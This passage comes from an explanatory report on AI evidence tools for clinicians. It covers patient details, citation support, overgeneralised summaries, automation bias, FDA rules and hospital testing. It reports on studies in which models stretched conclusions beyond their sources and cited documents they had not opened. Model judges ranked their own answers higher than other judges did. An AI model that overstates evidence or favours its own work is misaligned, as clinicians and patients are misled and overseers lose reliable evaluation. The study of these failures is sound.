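| High risk | 20% | 25% | 5 | 20 | 2 | 3 fewer events |
| Low risk | 4% | 25% | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 more event |
| Older, with three times the harm | 20% | 25% | 5 | 20 | 6 | 1 more event |
| Older, with a weaker effect | 20% | 10% | 2 | 50 | 2 | No difference |

The drug's benefit equals its harm when the baseline risk equals the harm rate divided by the relative risk reduction, here 2% / 25% = 8%. If the patient thinks a heart attack is twice as bad as a bleed, this threshold halves to 4%, and benefit equals harm for the low-risk patient.

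"Statins reduce heart attacks by 25%" gives only one of the numbers needed. To do the sum, a reader also needs:

- the risk without treatment, and the period it covers
- the range around the relative reduction
- how many extra people the drug harms over the same period
- which patients each figure comes from.

The range can change the decision. If the relative reduction could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the drug would prevent 2 to 8 events per 100 high-risk patients, and the net result would be between no difference and 6 fewer events. The period matters for the 84-year-old because a benefit that takes five years to appear is of little use to someone who may live only two.

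### Where an answer loses the patient

Relevant patient details can be lost as early as the query. CHADS₂, an older score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, use the score to show that only some missing facts matter. An 80-year-old with heart failure is at high risk regardless of the other factors. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes could score anything from 1 to 4 if the query leaves out age and stroke history.

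Such omissions are easy to overlook because the question still makes sense. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous question, which has several possible meanings, from an underspecified one, which is clear but lacks a fact needed to answer it. "Should this patient take a statin?" is underspecified.

A search can miss details about the patient even when the question includes them. In the pneumonia case described earlier, the search found material on the right disease but the wrong kind of patient, one who had caught it outside hospital. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, the search found no relevant passage for 37% of the exam-style questions, compared with 25% of the questions from real patients. Exam questions usually describe a patient at length, and the extra detail may have made the search less focused, but the exam questions may also have been harder.

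In one example in *PICOs-RAG* (2025), an ordinary search about a blocked nose returned the case of a 69-year-old man with pneumonia. The paper's system first rewrites the question in PICO form, so the search explicitly includes the population.

A model may also add a detail that the passage it quotes doesn't support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models text from heart and diabetes guidelines and asked them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation gave the dose but no starting week, so a reader can't tell whether the starting week came from the guideline or from the model's general knowledge.

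An AI judge found support for most of these additions elsewhere in the guideline text, including all but about 30 of Opus's roughly 350. Those 30, about 5% of all Opus's claims, may have come from general knowledge. Models rarely applied advice to a wider population than the guideline did, such as extending advice for people with diabetes to everyone, and none did so in more than 12 claims. But Zhang and colleagues had generated the questions from the guidelines, so the patients and the evidence usually matched, which made the test easier than a question about the 84-year-old would be.

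### Summaries that claim more than the studies

A model can also retrieve the right study but leave out the limits of its findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the trial report, two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary omitted the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

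To see how common this is, they collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole group without limits ("statins reduce heart attacks"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, DeepSeek included one in 46 of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 in 89. Across all the prompts tested, the rates for these three models were 26 to 73 percentage points higher than the rate for the abstracts. The rates for Claude models ranged from one point lower to 20 points higher.

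For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds ratios exaggerate differences in percentages when the outcome is common, as it was here, so the frequent description "nearly five times more likely" overstates the difference.

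Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse, roughly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion.

The study measured wording and did not judge whether the broader claims were wrong. Changing "aspirin reduced clots" to "aspirin reduces clots" counts as overgeneralising, though many doctors would see no harm in it. Omitting the dose or the age group is more serious. The study also covered only models from March 2025 or earlier.

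A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), looked for a possible cause. It presented 18 research conclusions, in unqualified, past-tense or hedged form, to 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople rated the unqualified versions as applying more widely than most scientists did, and the models' ratings were higher still. This may help explain why models write unqualified conclusions so often, but the study didn't test the models' summaries.

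A test of newer systems found a similar problem in long research reports on non-clinical questions. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) used an AI judge to compare each report's main conclusions with its cited sources. In every set of questions, the judge flagged at least 22% of each system's conclusions as materially stronger or broader than the evidence. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. These figures may be too high, because a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the judge's warnings.

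The systems seem to overstate conclusions partly because they read very little. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna 19%. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Either change alone reduced it much less. Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy instruction may have failed because it only warned against errors, though they also tested older models.

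### What happens when patient details change

Watanabe and colleagues built pairs of short cases from 15 clinical scores such as CHADS₂. Both cases in a pair lacked some facts, but in one the known facts were enough to determine the result. The model had to pick that case, and guessing would give a 50% error rate. The researchers then added a sentence to the other case that still left its result undetermined.

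| Model and reasoning setting | Errors with no addition | Errors after adding a relevant fact | Errors after adding an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 52.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 12.5% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

Adding one more relevant fact made the models more likely to pick the unsettled case, even though the decisive fact was still missing. Reasoning greatly reduced the errors overall, and for GPT-5.5 the remaining effect was small enough to be due to chance. A doctor who adds the woman's blood pressure and diabetes status to a query but leaves out her kidney function could therefore get a more confident answer that is no better supported.

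Models also differ in how much information they require before giving a diagnosis. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 invented cases, showing each case with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the facts. A model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. With every fact available, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 still asked for more in half of them. Qwen seemed more likely to diagnose when it received the fact it had asked for instead of a random one, but its diagnoses were not reliably better.

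Changes to a case description that should make no difference can also alter a model's answer. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), between 8.3% and 31.7% of diagnoses changed when researchers inserted irrelevant text or repeated or reworded facts already in the case. Extra software around the model cut this to between 1.1% and 3.8%. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender or tone without changing the clinical problem altered models' triage advice more than physicians'.

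None of these experiments tested a product like OpenEvidence, and they used tightly controlled cases. But they suggest that a user can check a tool by adding or removing one detail and asking again. If adding an eGFR of 25 doesn't change the answer about statins at all, the tool may not have used the eGFR.

### Patient data from the health record

Connecting a literature tool to the electronic health record could supply facts that a hurried doctor leaves out. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that OpenEvidence's connection is free, has been open to all American hospitals since December 2026, and works with any certified record system. The tool can combine published evidence with a hospital's protocols and a patient's data, such as several years of blood pressure readings. OpenEvidence says that more than 60%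 of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, used record data six months after launch. Doctors there are using the feature, but this figure doesn't show that it improves the answers they get.

Software can extract facts from records fairly well. Duke University's health system built Scout, which answers questions about a single patient's record and cites the notes or results it used, but doesn't recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Scout cut the time for a task by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. A check of 187 claims found none that were invented, though with a sample of that size the true rate of invented claims could still be as high as about 1.6%.

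For the 84-year-old, a connected tool could find her eGFR, her nine medicines and any earlier reaction to a statin. It could then search for trials in people with weak kidneys and warn about drug interactions. But if no trial has tested a statin alone in people like her, the tool could only make that gap clearer. Filling it would require a new analysis of past patients' records, which would have the weaknesses of any observational study.

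A record also contains out-of-date diagnoses, copied notes and facts irrelevant to the question. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) added up to five irrelevant earlier reports to chest X-ray cases. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, but general-purpose open models were more affected.

Another risk is that a tool mixes up patients. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a system that wrote X-ray reports using other patients' reports as examples. The system copied mentions of those patients' devices and medical history into the new reports, including the phrase "right breast is absent". A literature tool that reads a case report alongside a patient's record could make a similar mistake.

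The software may also search too little of the record. At Duke, searching a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke has since replaced the all-time option with a two-year window. A search would now miss a stroke from five years ago unless a note from the last two years mentions it, and missing it could greatly change the patient's estimated risk.

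Privacy becomes harder to protect once a tool can read the patient's record. OpenEvidence now offers hospitals a business associate agreement, the contract that US health-privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient information. A hospital still needs to know which parts of the record leave its systems, how long the company keeps them, and whether the company can use them to improve its products or choose advertisements.

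In Duke's security review of Scout, testers tried to pull one patient's data into another patient's answers and failed. But they found that an early version relied on the main record system to limit which patients a user could see, instead of enforcing those limits itself. The logs of users' questions also needed to be independently verifiable. Duke fixed both problems before opening Scout to the whole health system.

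For a single question, a doctor may not need the connection. The doctor can give the tool the most important facts without the patient's name or record number by entering "woman in her eighties, eGFR 25, no previous heart attack or stroke" and her list of medicines.

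## Checking a cited answer before acting on it

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) sets out three questions about references in health information generally. A clinician can ask them about a reference in an answer: does the source exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for this patient and this decision? Clicking the link usually settles the first question, but the other two require reading the source.

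In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a one-paragraph letter on hospital patients who had received at least one dose of an opioid. Among nearly 12,000 of them, the letter reported only four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. Later papers often cited the letter as evidence that opioids seldom cause addiction, even in long-term treatment.

Suppose a literature tool generates the sentence "Addiction is rare in patients who take opioids for chronic pain" and links to this letter. The letter is real, but it doesn't support the sentence, because the patients were in hospital and some may have had a single dose. Changing the sentence to "Addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids" would fix that. The letter would still be the wrong source for a doctor considering years of treatment for back pain, since it describes different patients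 and doesn't report how long anyone took the drugs. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* suggests that failure to evaluate sources may have played a role in the opioid crisis, and advises clinicians to prefer tools that cite sources and to evaluate those sources.

The labels beside a reference don't replace that step. According to OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?*, the tool's reference list highlights sources that are highly relevant, new or from top journals, and the 1980 letter appeared in a top journal.

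### What studies of citations have measured

Fabricated references now seem to be very rare in OpenEvidence. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the references were independent, a fabrication rate above about 0.06% would be unlikely. Most of the references were recent and from high-impact journals. Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

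SourceCheckup, an automated test that Kevin Wu and other Stanford researchers published in 2025, measures whether cited sources support an answer. It splits the answer into separate statements and compares each one with the text of the sources. It then reports how many links work, how many statements are supported by at least one source, and how many answers have every statement supported. The team describes an early version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*.

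Across seven models and 800 medical questions, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵). More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers. A clinician who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

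Those models are now old, and none was a specialised clinical tool. The evidence on commercial tools is thinner. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice for health librarians in Wisconsin, describes a study in which Paije Wilson and four colleagues asked OpenEvidence about drug treatment. They found inaccuracies in its answers and in how it summarised its sources, a problem that *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* also noted. No one seems to have measured on a large scale how often any commercial clinical tool's citations support its answers. In the academic experiments described earlier, models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, which is a reason not to assume that the commercial rate is high.

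A real paper can contain fake references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the fabrication rate rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Researchers checked 30 references in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery and found that 60% were made up. Such papers are still uncommon, but they are a reason to look for the original study when a tool cites a review or the introduction of another paper.

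### A check that takes a few minutes

OpenEvidence returned about 33 references per prompt in Lotan and colleagues' study. Reading them all at two minutes each would take more than an hour. It is more practical to check the one or two sentences in the answer that would change what the clinician does.

For example, a doctor asks whether a 70-year-old who has just had a heart attack needs a beta-blocker. The patient's ejection fraction is 45%. The tool answers that beta-blockers do not reduce deaths or further heart attacks in patients who receive modern treatment, and it cites REDUCE-AMI, one of the trials described earlier. The doctor can check this answer in five steps:

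1. Open the source behind the sentence that drives the decision. Here it is the claim of no benefit, because the doctor would leave out the drug on the strength of it. Look for the claim in the paper's results, since an introduction often repeats findings from elsewhere.
2. Compare the study's PICO with the patient. REDUCE-AMI enrolled people with an ejection fraction of 50% or more, so this patient could not have taken part.
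3. Read the effect and its interval. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.16. The trial didn't show a benefit, but its result is compatible with anything from a 21% lower rate of events to a 16% higher one, so "do not reduce" is too strong.
4. Check the date and whether the journal has retracted the paper. The PubMed record normally shows a retraction notice, and a quick search there can find later work. This trial came out in 2024. A pooled analysis from the following year covers patients with an ejection fraction of 40–49% and gives a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97).
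5. Look for what the answer leaves out. This one never mentions ejection fraction, or other reasons to take a beta-blocker, such as angina.

The doctor now has a reason to consider the drug. The doctor could have found the problem by comparing this patient's ejection fraction of 45% with the abstract's conclusion, which limits the finding to patients with a preserved ejection fraction. Checking only that the link worked, or reading the conclusion without making that comparison, would not have revealed it.

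If a paper is behind a paywall, the clinician may be able to read only the abstract. That is often enough to compare the main population and read the main result, but not to check finer details. When the decision depends on a sentence about a dose, the official drug label is usually quicker to check than a trial. If the clinician can't confirm a sentence and a mistake would be serious, it is sensible to treat the sentence as unsupported and use another source or call a colleague.

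### Finding what an answer leaves out

Omissions are the hardest errors to find by checking citations, because omitted advice has no citation to check. Suppose an answer recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection, and every reference supports it, but the answer doesn't mention kidney function. The drug works less well and causes more harm when the kidneys are failing, yet a clinician could open every link without learning that the answer should have warned about this.

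In the revised NOHARM study, which used a strict grader, omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, such as what to tell the patient or when to repeat a test. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks identical to a complete one, and that readers come to trust a system that is usually accurate.

To notice a gap in the answer, the clinician needs a separate list of what it should contain. The easiest way to get one is to jot down a plan before reading the answer, because it may be hard to think of anything else afterward. A full guideline or reference article can also work, because it usually has standard headings for doses, monitoring and patients who should not take the drug. The nitrofurantoin problem would appear under the last of these.

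A reader can also ask the tool a new question about the gap, such as "Who should not take nitrofurantoin?" The search will then target passages about harms, which the first question may not have retrieved. A different tool may help too, since models from different companies make partly different mistakes. But agreement between two tools is weaker reassurance than it seems. Peng and Feng warn that both may depend on overlapping sources, although they note that there is little direct evidence of how often this happens with health questions.

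Doximity has physicians review AI answers through a system called PeerCheck. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that every answer is reviewed, but Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes a review of only a subset. Palmer's account is more plausible, because a specialist can't review a new answer in the seconds before a doctor reads it. A reviewer who knows the field can spot an omission that a citation check would miss. OpenEvidence objects that physicians can't see this kind of review and have to trust the result. OpenEvidence's own evidence grades are visible to every user, but they rate the research behind an answer and wouldn't reveal a missing warning.

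### What happens to clinicians' decisions

There is little evidence that literature tools change decisions. In 2025, Hurt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested OpenEvidence on five primary-care cases involving common chronic conditions. Four physicians rated the answers from 0 to 4. The averages were 3.55 for clarity, 3.75 for relevance, 3.35 for evidence-based support and 3.60 for satisfaction, but only 1.95 for impact on the decision. The tool's recommendations agreed with the physician's plan in every case, so it mostly reinforced existing plans. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*, a later case report, cites the study as evidence that the tool performs comparably to physicians.

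The impact score was low partly because the study was retrospective and the physicians had already made their decisions. Confirmation can still help a doctor who is unsure, but it is harmful if the tool endorses a wrong plan, for instance because the doctor worded the question around that plan. Five cases in which the tool and the physician agreed can't show how often this happens.

NOHARM's experiment with 101 physicians, described earlier, is the closest thing to a randomised trial of literature tools with published results. Plans scored higher when physicians could use any resource than when they had no AI. The physicians used many different products, including general chatbots, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of literature tools. In a later analysis, Wu and colleagues linked only some of the products to better plans, but this may reflect differences between the physicians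 who chose each product.

A more direct trial, Montefiore Medical Center's *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions*, was designed to measure how each tool affects internists' diagnoses and treatment decisions. Its record lists 41 participants and a start date of July 2025, and the trial was due to finish that year. No results seem to have appeared yet.

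Better clinical decisions may not lead to better health. Epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) summarises a trial of a different kind of AI tool, built into routine visits at 16 primary-care clinics. The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment decisions, but patients' outcomes did not improve in the short term.

### Automation bias and unopened links

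Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a step in a patient's care because the machine's answer left it out.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

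| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Reading an image also differs from reading a cited paragraph. Still, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

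NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a newer, text-based trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for half of the physicians and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other half. About 70% of participants in each group consulted them. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course reduced this effect.

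Links ought to weaken automation bias because they make an answer easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to AI as its output became harder to verify. It also cites evidence that showing reasons for an AI's advice doesn't consistently help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Links could also increase trust in wrong answers if they reassure clinicians who don't open them. Peng and Feng hypothesize that visible citations may act as a "stopping cue" when checking takes a lot of effort, but they have no data on this.

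A randomised study cited in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* found that clinicians trusted AI recommendations substantially more when these were presented as separate claims, each linked to a guideline. This layout makes the recommendations easier to check, but greater trust is an improvement only if the claims are accurate.

No published study seems to report how often users of a clinical literature tool click through to the cited sources, though OpenEvidence could presumably count this from its own logs. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians told interviewers that they check answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread them, or challenge the model with more questions. Some also look at the references, and one uses the AI search engine Perplexity because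 it shows its sources. Interviews can't measure how common each habit is.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that doctors learn how far to trust the tool by starting with questions they can already answer and then branching out. This is a reasonable way to begin, but good answers on familiar topics don't show how the tool will do on unfamiliar ones. Clinicians have most reason to open the source when a question falls outside their field, as many questions put to OpenEvidence do.

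### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January, FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the exemption. The software has to meet all four criteria:

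1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

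Software that fails any of these criteria is a device and may come under FDA oversight. One of the agency's examples of exempt software matches a patient's information to peer-reviewed papers on related topics, which is close to what a literature tool does when it connects to health records. Such software still has to meet the fourth criterion to be exempt.

Citations alone probably don't satisfy that criterion as the FDA interprets it. The agency wants software to identify its sources, including the date or version of a guideline, but it also recommends a plain-language account of how the software produces its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing.

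The most relevant example is a program that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The FDA expects it to explain how it selected the studies, identify the full reports, and briefly describe each study's strength, such as its size and whether it was randomised. It should also show which studies best match the patient and give the reasons for the ranking, along with warnings from the current drug labels. A paragraph with numbered links would provide only a small part of this. With an evidence grade added, a clinician would know something about the strength of the studies, but still not how the search chose them or which ones it left out.

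A company could argue that its product qualifies anyway, because the guidance is not binding and developers may comply with the law in other ways. The law also depends on what the software is intended to make possible, and doesn't require the clinician to open a source. A tool could therefore meet the condition even if most of its users never check an answer, although the FDA gives automation bias as one reason for its interpretation.

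The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, even when its citations are good, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical. This matters for general literature tools because the same product may answer a routine question about cholesterol in a clinic and an urgent one about stroke in an emergency department.

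Palmer reports that the FDA doesn't regulate the clinical chatbots now in wide use. Lazarus describes the agency's position as looser since January, while states have passed more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026. Most require a person to approve an AI-assisted decision before it reaches a patient. Courts haven't settled whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company is liable when a model's suggestion is wrong.

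## Testing a tool before a hospital adopts it

A clinician can check a single answer by opening its sources. A hospital choosing a tool for hundreds of clinicians also needs to know how often the answers are wrong, and on which kinds of question. The two published comparisons from June 2026 disagree, and their questions may differ from those its own staff ask. The hospital can run its own test in five steps:

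1. Collect a random sample of questions that its clinicians have asked.
2. Label each question by the state of its evidence.
3. Write down the correct answer, or the correct abstention, before running any tool.
4. Have specialists grade the answers without knowing which tool wrote them.
5. Report the results for each label separately.

### Building the question set

Test questions taken from one product's logs will probably favour that product. A hospital can instead ask randomly chosen clinicians from every department to write down each question that comes up over two weeks, including those they never look up. Testers should remove anything that identifies a patient but otherwise keep the wording, because a tidied question may contain details that a busy doctor would leave out.

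A librarian and a clinician then search separately for studies that match each question's PICO and agree on a label before anyone runs a tool.

| Label | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Does sugar gel prevent low blood sugar in at-risk newborns? | Yes, modestly (relative risk 0.87), with high certainty |
| Thin | After exposure to Covid-19 at school, does daily testing lead to more infections than isolation? | Uncertain, because the only trial is compatible with fewer infections or more |
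| Superseded or disputed | Does a heart attack survivor with a preserved ejection fraction need a beta-blocker? | Probably little or no benefit, although older trials and the American guideline favour the drug |
| Poor patient fit | Would a statin help an 84-year-old woman with advanced kidney disease? | An estimate, labelled as an extrapolation and rated as less certain than the trial results |
| Novel | For stubborn constipation, does colchicine or misoprostol lead to fewer emergency visits? | An abstention, perhaps with what is known about each drug |

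The reference answer should list the statements an answer must contain, including warnings, so that graders notice omissions. If a tool cites a relevant study that both searchers missed, the searchers should correct the label and the reference answer, then regrade every tool on that question.

A random sample of 200 questions might include only 20 novel ones. The hospital can add more to measure performance on them more precisely, as long as it weights the overall score by each question type's share of the original sample.

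### Why the mix of questions matters

Suppose, for simplicity, that every question is either answered or novel, and that tool A is right on 90% of answered questions and 30% of novel ones, while tool B is right on 75% of each.

overall score = share answered × score on answered + share novel × score on novel

| Share of questions that are answered | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% | 75% |
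| 50% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60% | 75% |

The tools perform equally well when 75% of the questions are answered, so a heart clinic and a burns unit in the same hospital could have good reasons to prefer different tools. A vendor that tested tool A only on questions drawn from guidelines would correctly report 90%, but that figure would be of little use to the burns unit.

An overall score also gives all failures equal weight. A confident answer to a novel question can do more harm than a needless refusal of a question the literature already answers, so the report should give separate counts for the two.

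### What a sample can prove

A tool that makes no serious errors in a test may still make them in use. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no serious errors in the test.

| Questions with no serious error | True rate could be as high as |
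|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If clinicians ask 10,000 questions a month, a serious error rate of 1% means 100 serious errors. A test of 100 questions spread evenly over the five labels has only 20 for each, so a tool that made no serious errors on the novel questions could still have an error rate as high as 14% on them. These limits assume that graders catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the rates in the table roughly double.

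Comparing two tools takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because only the questions that one tool gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose there are 20 such questions. If tool A gets 12 of them right and tool B gets the other 8, the difference could easily be chance. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time if the tools were equally good.

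### Who grades the answers

Graders should work in the specialty the question is about, but even specialists disagree. When two physicians in Feng and colleagues' study judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the measure. It therefore makes sense to have two people grade each answer and a third settle disagreements. At five minutes per answer, two graders would need 100 hours between them to grade two tools' answers to 300 questions.

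A language model could do the grading much faster. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five models filled in the blanks on 3,800 German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine model judges, who could see each flashcard's own answer, then marked the models' answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained.

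On 200 questions that all ten physicians had marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The weakest judge, a small open model, had a kappa of 0.327. A panel of five models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Model judges did much worse in Feng and colleagues' study, where they judged long answers to clinicians' questions without a reference answer. They usually agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three models' judgments gave −0.067. Flashcards are easier to mark than long answers, so having a reference answer may explain only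 part of the difference between the studies.

### Models that prefer their own answers

GPT-5.5 did badly as a judge partly because it favoured its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this tendency in eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered Feng and colleagues' 620 questions, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The study covers 13,760 judgments, including those from further tests such as 200 simulated patient consultations.

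The main measure compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the rank the other seven judges give the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers between first and second, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth, a bias of 2.94 places.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's | Rank bias |
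|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight models favoured their own answers when ranking, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias was smaller in the simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. A judge with a low figure can still be biased. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much.

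Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see them. Removing the grading criteria left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Giving the judges a reference answer may not remove the bias either. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of the five models that marked their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more likely to call them correct than judges from other model families were. Length also mattered in Ansari and colleagues' study, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places.

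Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so a model that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right. Self-grading would still be unsafe, because a model may wrongly write that a drug is harmless in pregnancy and then, because of the same error, mark that answer as correct.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, concludes that model judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts, but their reliability varies with the task, the grading criteria and the model. A hospital can reasonably use a model judge to mark large numbers of answers against physician-written reference answers if the judge comes from a different model family than the tools under test and has agreed well with the hospital's own physicians on a sample. If a vendor does not disclose which model its product uses, judges from two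 or three families are safer than one.

Physicians should still grade answers to questions where the evidence is thin, disputed or missing, because a model judge rarely abstains when it can't grade an answer reliably. The typical physician in Philipp and colleagues' study abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash didn't abstain on any of the 19,000 answers.

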